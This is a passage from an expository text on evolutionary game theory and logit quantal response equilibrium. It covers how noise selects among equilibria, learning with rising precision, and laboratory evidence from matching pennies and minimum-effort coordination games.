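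In *How Noise Matters* (working paper 1994, journal version 2003), Blume studied which kinds of noise select the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-by-two games with a single large population. Let the log odds of choosing X over Y be λg(d), where d is the payoff advantage of X. As the share of people playing X rises from zero to one, d rises linearly from −A to B, where A and B are the losses from deviating when everyone plays Y and X respectively. The long-run log odds of everyone playing X rather than everyone playing Y are roughly λ times the sum of g(d) as people switch from Y to X one at a time. If g(−d) = −g(d), so that the names of the actions don't matter, the terms at d and −d cancel wherever both lie between −A and B. The remaining terms favour the equilibrium with the larger deviation loss, which is the risk-dominant one. If g lacks this symmetry, the noise selects the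 other equilibrium in at least one coordination game.

Even symmetric kinds of noise can select different equilibria when payoffs are not linear. Suppose joining a network is worth 7p² − 2 more than staying out when a share p has joined. If all mistakes are equally likely, the long-run outcome depends only on the tipping point, which is about 53%. This is more than half, so people stay out in the long run. Under logit noise, the outcome also depends on the size of the gains. Their average over all p is positive, at 1/3, so people join.

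In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) let the probability of a mistake vary freely with the state of the population. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. After a mismatch, action 2 pays 4 and action 1 pays nothing. Action 1 is the better reply only if more than 60% of the others choose it. A large population therefore leaves action 2 only if about 60% of its members make mistakes, but leaves action 1 if about 40% do, so action 2 is selected when mistakes are equally likely in every state. But people who already earn 8 have little reason to experiment. If the mistake probability is ε in the states that lead to action 2 and εᵃ in those that lead to action 1, action 1 is selected instead once 0.4a exceeds 0.6, or a > 3/2.

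Bergin and Lipman proved that suitable mistake rates that all go to zero can support any long-run outcome possible without mistakes. Any selection therefore comes from restrictions on those rates. Logit restricts them by making mistakes rarer when they lose more, so mistakes are rarer at action 2, where they lose 6, than at action 1, where they lose 4. Van Damme and Weibull reached a similar conclusion in 1998 by assuming that players incur control costs to reduce their mistakes. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that their result comes from the players' attention to payoff losses, not from the control costs.

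Some evolutionary models have noise but no random escapes. Hofbauer, in *Equilibrium Selection*, adds a constant mutation rate ε to the replicator dynamics, in which the share of an action grows if it earns more than average. A population with n actions then follows

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(uᵢ − average payoff) + ε(1 − nxᵢ).

Dividing the rest-point equation by xᵢ shows that uᵢ + ε/xᵢ is the same for every action. This is the condition for the logarithmic regularizer with τ = ε. Lowering ε therefore follows the logarithmic path, which leads to X in the running game.

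### Experience and rising precision

McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate payoffs more precisely as they gained experience, so λ would rise and play would move along the path of logit equilibria. If the noise were the sampling error in an average of n observations, its standard deviation would fall as 1/√n, and λ would double each time n quadrupled.

In smoothed fictitious play, each player tracks how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays a logit response to those frequencies. After t rounds, a new observation changes the frequencies by only about 1/t, so the randomness averages out. The frequencies drift towards the players' current logit responses and can converge only to a logit equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved convergence for several classes of games, including zero-sum and potential games.

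An equilibrium of the running game is stable under this drift if a small change in one player's behaviour shrinks after a round of replies. The round multiplies it by

1600λ²x(1 − x)y(1 − y),

which never rises above 0.63 on the principal branch. If λ rises slowly enough, the players therefore stay close to the branch and end up at Y.

If λ rises quickly, the players can end up at X. Suppose λ is already 1 when they start, and each player's record of playing X is one half. Player 1 then nearly always plays Y and player 2 nearly always plays X. When player 2's record reaches 75%, player 1's has fallen only to about 25%, far above the 5% at which player 2 would switch to Y. Player 1 then switches to X, as in the tracing procedure, and both stay there. McKelvey and Palfrey's story therefore leads to the limiting logit equilibrium only if λ grows slowly compared with the speed at which players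 update their records.

Rising precision can also stop play from changing in logit-response dynamics. If λ = k ln t in period t, a mistake that loses ℓ has probability of about t^(−kℓ), and such mistakes recur forever only if kℓ is at most 1. With k between 1/19 and 1, play is certain to leave Y and eventually stays at X permanently. With k above 1, it may stay at Y forever. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with changing mutation rates*, studied mutation rates that decline to zero and found that the usual long-run prediction still holds if play remains ergodic, meaning that its starting point eventually stops mattering. The conditions for this become more restrictive as the population grows.

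### Jumps and hysteresis

As λ rises, players cannot follow the principal branch past a point where it turns back, because λ falls along the next part of the branch. In the variant of the running game where a match on Y pays player 1 only 56, the first turning point is at λ = 0.1153, with player 1 playing X 32% of the time and player 2 65%. Just above this value, the only logit equilibrium has probabilities of 56% and 76%, so behaviour has to jump to it. If λ then fell again, the players would stay on the upper part of the branch until λ = 0.1142, where player 1's probability would drop from 45% to 29%. Between these two values of λ, behaviour depends on whether λ entered the range from below or above, a dependence on history called hysteresis.

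In this variant, the jump lands on a later part of the same branch, so the players still end up at X. In the original running game, hysteresis can change the final outcome. Suppose the players have settled near X and many newcomers arrive, which lowers λ below 0.121. The equilibrium near X disappears, and player 1's probability of X falls from 57% to about 12%. As the newcomers gain experience, λ slowly rises again and the players follow the principal branch to Y. The same disturbance would not move players from Y to X, because the equilibrium near Y lies on the principal branch.

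### When precision stops rising

Compte questions whether experience must raise precision. Estimates improve with experience if opponents' behaviour is steady, but greater precision among players may make that behaviour unsteady. In Compte's model, λ therefore rises only as long as repeated logit replies converge.

In the running game the replies always converge, so precision rises without limit and play approaches Y. In the matching pennies game with a = 9, the replies start to cycle when λ is about 0.75. At that point player 1 plays Up 78% of the time and player 2 plays Left 30% of the time, compared with 50% and 17% in the Nash equilibrium.

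Learning can also stop in a game with a strict equilibrium. The table gives a player's own payoffs in one of Compte's examples.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Player plays 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player plays 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Player plays 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

It is a strict equilibrium for both players to choose action 4, and its payoff is never lower than that of action 1. But action 1's payoff is almost as high, so players keep choosing it. This makes action 2 attractive, which makes action 3 attractive and then action 4 again. Precision (λ) stops rising at about 2.42, where players choose action 4 only 30% of the time. The replies would settle down again if λ were above 29, but players who improve gradually never reach that level. If the payoff of 0.9 were 0.49 instead, this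 barrier would disappear and both players would learn to choose action 4.

Compte finds the same contrast between auctions when bidders choose what fraction of their value to bid. Precision rises without limit in first-price auctions unless the bidders' values are very similar, but in all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, it stops rising in a wide range of cases.

These barriers depend on how fast players adjust. In Compte's model, players switch completely to their new logit responses at every step. Under smoothed fictitious play, where players adjust more gradually, the logit equilibrium of the matching pennies game is stable at every λ. Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment would raise the limit on precision and bring behaviour closer to Nash equilibrium.

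## Evidence from laboratory games

Experiments can test whether logit equilibrium describes noisy play and whether groups end up at the equilibrium that the principal branch selects. Games with only one equilibrium can test only the first, and McKelvey and Palfrey's fits come from such games.

### Fits to games with one equilibrium

Researchers usually estimate λ by finding the logit equilibrium that makes the observed choices most probable. McKelvey and Palfrey did this for several earlier experiments, including one by Jack Ochs on a version of matching pennies. Player 1 gets 4 if the players choose Up and Left, and 1 if they choose Down and Right. Otherwise player 2 gets 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 plays Up 50% of the time and player 2 plays Left 20% of the time. Bland and Turocy reproduced the estimates, with λ measured per 1982 cent.

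| Periods | Up, observed | Left, observed | Up, fitted | Left, fitted | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% | 38.3% | 1.86 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 61.0% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 61.4% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | 50.0% | 20.0% | No limit |

The fit is very close in periods 33–48. In the first 16 periods, it is good for player 2 but not for player 1, whose behaviour was closer to the Nash equilibrium. The estimates give some support to the idea that λ rises with experience, although the estimated λ fell slightly before it doubled.

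The estimate for the last four periods is infinite because the Nash equilibrium is the model's closest point to the observed play, not because play reached that equilibrium. Player 1 chose Up less than half the time, which cannot happen in any logit equilibrium of this game. If it did, player 2 would play Left more than half the time, which would make Up the better action, so player 1 would choose it more than half the time.

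Estimates from small samples also vary a lot by chance. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, simulated 100 samples of Ochs's game, each with 50 plays and a true λ of 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2. By Turocy's count, each of Ochs's first three blocks contains about 2,000 choices per role, so chance is unlikely to explain the doubling of λ in the third block.

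McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates also differ between experiments. In the same units, λ is about 1.3 for a four-action game studied by Barry O'Neill and about 0.25 for a five-action game studied by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. Part of the difference seems to come from the size of the payoffs. Multiplying each λ by the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs gives about 12 for O'Neill's game, 3 for Rapoport and Boebel's, and 2 to 4 for Ochs's first three blocks. On this measure, Ochs's subjects were about as precise as Rapoport and Boebel's, although λ was at least six times as high for Ochs's subjects.

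Since unrestricted noise can fit any single game, as Haile and colleagues proved, comparisons between games are a stronger test.

### Multiplying the payoffs

If λ is fixed, multiplying all payoffs by a constant greater than 1 should affect play in the same way as raising λ. For example, if Ochs's subjects had a λ of 1.57, paying them about 2.1 times as much should reduce how often Player 2 plays Left from 40% to 30%, the same change as in the table between periods 17–32 and 33–48.

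McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested this prediction in games with a single mixed equilibrium and found little support for it. Their result also weakens the logit account of selection, because raising player 2's payoffs by 16% switches the selection in the running game from Y to X only if, as the model assumes, player 2 becomes more careful when more money is at stake.

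Letting players differ in λ improved the fit significantly. Researchers usually estimate a single λ for a whole pool of subjects, but *Homogeneity Bias* points out that error rates should be expected to vary within a large population. Differences between people can also make λ appear to fall when payoffs rise.

Suppose half the players have a λ of 0.05 and half have a λ of 0.5. If one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other, the group chooses the better action 63% of the time, which corresponds to a single λ of 0.26. If all payoffs are five times as large, the group chooses it 81% of the time, which corresponds to a single λ of 0.14. The estimate falls by almost half even though no player's λ has changed. The players with the higher λ were already choosing well, so the group improves less than a single logit curve predicts.

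### Different precisions and different beliefs

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, had 74 students play 17 games once each, with a new opponent every time. They compared logit equilibrium with three other models:

- In heterogeneous logit equilibrium, players have different λs and know how λ varies among the others.
- In the cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random. The rest choose best replies, each believing that everyone else reasons fewer steps ahead than they do.
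- In the truncated model, players differ in λ and each believes that everyone else is less precise.

The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower numbers mean a better fit. Random choice scores 1,329, and no model can score below 1,055.

| Model | Separate parameters for each game | Same parameters for all games |
|---|---|---|
| Logit equilibrium with one λ | 1,134 | 1,192 |
| Heterogeneous logit equilibrium | 1,132 | 1,183 |
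| Cognitive hierarchy | 1,103 | 1,239 |
| Truncated model | 1,093 | 1,164 |

Cognitive hierarchy fits better than logit when each game has its own parameters, but much worse when all games must share the same parameters, so logit carries over better from one game to another. Still, when logit's λ is estimated separately for each game, it ranges from 0.03 to 0.98 and is infinite in two games, even though the same students played for payoffs of similar size. Allowing only λ to differ between players does not significantly improve the fit in any single game. Incorrect beliefs about other players seem to matter more.

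One of the games, a version of matching pennies, gives some evidence on duplicated actions. For player 1, Up yields 50 against Left and 10 against Right, and Down yields 10 against Left and 20 against Right. Player 2 gets 10 for Up and Left or Down and Right, and 20 otherwise. Down and Right are each listed twice. In the fitted logit equilibrium, player 1 chooses Up 51% of the time, because the model treats each copy of Down as a separate action. The students chose Up 78% of the time, so they gave the copies much less weight than the model does.

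But the copies may have affected what player 2 expected. Player 2 chose Left 71% of the time, although Right paid more against player 1's actual play. Left is the better reply to an opponent who plays each of the three listed actions equally often. Without the extra copy, player 2 would be indifferent between Left and Right against an opponent who mixed evenly. Such an effect would support starting the path at uniform play over listed actions, at least as a description of beliefs, but the evidence comes from only one game.

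The same students played 25 rounds of a betting game with private information. In the Nash equilibrium reached by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, the two players never both agree to bet, because each should suspect that an opponent who is willing to bet knows something they don't. Betting was still common and declined only slowly. Letting λ rise over the rounds improved the logit model's log-likelihood by less than two points, so there was little sign of the growing precision that McKelvey and Palfrey expected.

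### Estimating λ when there are several equilibria

In games with several equilibria, the estimation method can determine which equilibrium is selected before anyone looks at the data. Bland and Turocy define the best fit as the point with the highest likelihood on any branch of logit equilibria, but researchers often search only the principal branch, which is easy to trace from uniform play. Turocy notes that Gambit's estimation program does this too.

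Suppose subjects in the running game play X 95% of the time in both roles. On the principal branch, player 1 never plays X more than half the time. The point on that branch with the highest likelihood is uniform play, so a program that searches only this branch estimates λ as zero, meaning that the subjects choose at random. A search of all branches finds a λ of about 0.17, where player 1 plays X 94% of the time and player 2 plays it 95% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore look completely random or fairly precise, depending on which branches the program searches.

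A group that plays Y nearly all the time would get a high λ and a good fit from the principal branch. That would show that logit equilibrium can describe play near Y, but not that it correctly predicted Y, because the search had already ruled out X. To test the selection, a researcher would have to fit all the branches and count how many groups' play is closest to the principal branch.

The principal branch is a reasonable place to start. Bland and Turocy point out that it may be the most relevant branch when behaviour is noisy, and in the running game it is the only branch when λ is below 0.121. Searching the other branches can be difficult in large games. Even deciding whether a game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

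Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed a method in 2005 that does not use branches or assume anything about selection. It assumes that players know how often the others choose each action, calculates expected payoffs from the observed frequencies, and fits an ordinary logit curve to each player's choices. For the group that plays X 95% of the time, it also gives a λ of about 0.17.

This method's weakness is that small changes in the data can reverse its result. For the last four periods of Ochs's experiment, it estimates a λ of zero, while the search over logit equilibria gives an infinite one. Player 1 chose Up slightly less than half the time, which made Left the better action for player 2, who chose it only 28.5% of the time. The players would have earned more in total by mixing evenly against the observed frequencies, so the method estimates that they chose at random. Bland and Turocy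 show that this can happen however close play is to the Nash equilibrium. In Turocy's simulations with a true λ of 1.5, the method also gave a lower average estimate, 1.35 instead of 1.50.

### The cost of effort

Coordination games in which players choose how much effort to make are a better test of selection. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In their minimum-effort games, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. A player who chose x received, in dollars,

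0.6 + 0.2 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.1x.

It is a Nash equilibrium for all players to choose the same effort, whatever its level. A player who alone raises effort by one unit spends 10 cents and gains nothing, while a player who alone lowers it by one unit saves 10 cents but loses 20. The equilibria are the same if a unit of effort costs 5 or 15 cents.

The logit prediction does change with the cost of effort. Raising effort from k to k + 1 changes the expected payoff by 0.2 times the probability that all the others choose more than k, minus the cost of the extra unit. The table applies this to two players with a λ of 10 per dollar, which makes an action 2.7 times as likely as one worth 10 cents less.

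| Cost of a unit of effort | Mean effort in logit equilibrium | End of the principal branch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 6.5 | Both choose 7 |
| 10 cents | 4.0 | Both choose 4 |
| 15 cents | 1.5 | Both choose 1 |

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported in 2005 that subjects chose lower efforts when effort cost more. This supports logit over a theory based only on the set of Nash equilibria, but risk dominance also favours lower effort when the cost is higher.

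Group size also matters. With 15 players and a cost of 10 cents, the chance that all 14 others choose more than 1 is only about 12% under uniform play, too low to make any effort above 1 worthwhile. Lower efforts then become more common, which reduces the chance further, and the principal branch leads to everyone choosing 1. In Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, effort fell towards the lowest level as the game was repeated. Simon Anderson, Goeree and Holt compared the logit limit with such outcomes in 2001.

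### First choices in coordination games

The beginning of the path fits the same experiments much less well. In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008) compared several models on subjects' first choices in five of Van Huyck and colleagues' games. The alternatives included the payoff-dominant equilibrium with random errors, in which everyone aims for 7, and a level-k model, in which a level-1 player chooses the best reply to uniform play and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1.

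In two of the games, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. One game penalized players more the further they were from the median, and the other paid nothing to anyone who missed it. The table gives log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero mean a better fit. For logit and level-k, it shows whichever of two versions fits better. In one version players treat the others' choices as independent, and in the other they treat the others as a single person.

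| Game | Most common first choice | Random choice | Logit | Level-k | Payoff dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 14–16 players, effort costs 10 cents | 5 | −208.2 | −208.1 | −207.8 | −187.0 |
| Minimum, 14–16 players, effort is free | 7 | −177.1 | −111.8 | −69.7 | −100.4 |
| Minimum, 2 players, effort costs 10 cents | 7 | −58.4 | −58.4 | −58.4 | −57.9 |
| Median, 9 players, growing penalty | 5 | −52.5 | −44.2 | −48.3 | −46.9 |
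| Median, 9 players, nothing for a miss | 7 | −52.5 | −41.0 | −37.6 | −42.0 |

Payoff dominance fits better than logit in all three minimum-effort games, and logit fits better in both median games. In the first game, logit fits hardly better than random choice. Subjects started with fairly high efforts, while logit players who treat the others as independent would favour low efforts at any positive λ. Logit therefore predicts the large groups' final efforts but not their initial ones.

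The game with free effort shows one reason for the poor fit. Choosing 7 can never hurt, and most subjects seem to have noticed this. But a logit player who expects 14 others to choose independently, with each effort level equally likely, gains less than a thousandth of a cent from raising effort from 4 to 5, and so has almost no reason to prefer 7. The fit improves greatly if the model assumes that players treat the others as a single person. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that this assumption usually improved the fit of the other models too.

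These results concern first choices, and Goeree and Holt have suggested using logit equilibrium only for behaviour after learning. But first choices still matter for selection. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that the equilibrium each group reached in these experiments depended on its history. The principal branch gives the same prediction for every group playing a given game, so it cannot explain why groups end up at different equilibria.

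Level-k players do not try to select an equilibrium. In the running game, a level-1 player 1 chooses Y and a level-1 player 2 chooses X, since these are the best replies to uniform play. At level 2, they choose X and Y respectively. Two players of the same level therefore choose different actions, while a level-1 player and a level-2 player match on the level-1 player's choice.

Logit and risk dominance predict the same endpoint in the minimum-effort games, but the running game would also separate them. An experimenter could multiply player 2's payoffs by four and see whether groups move from Y to X, as logit predicts if both players are equally precise. Risk dominance and level-k predict no change.
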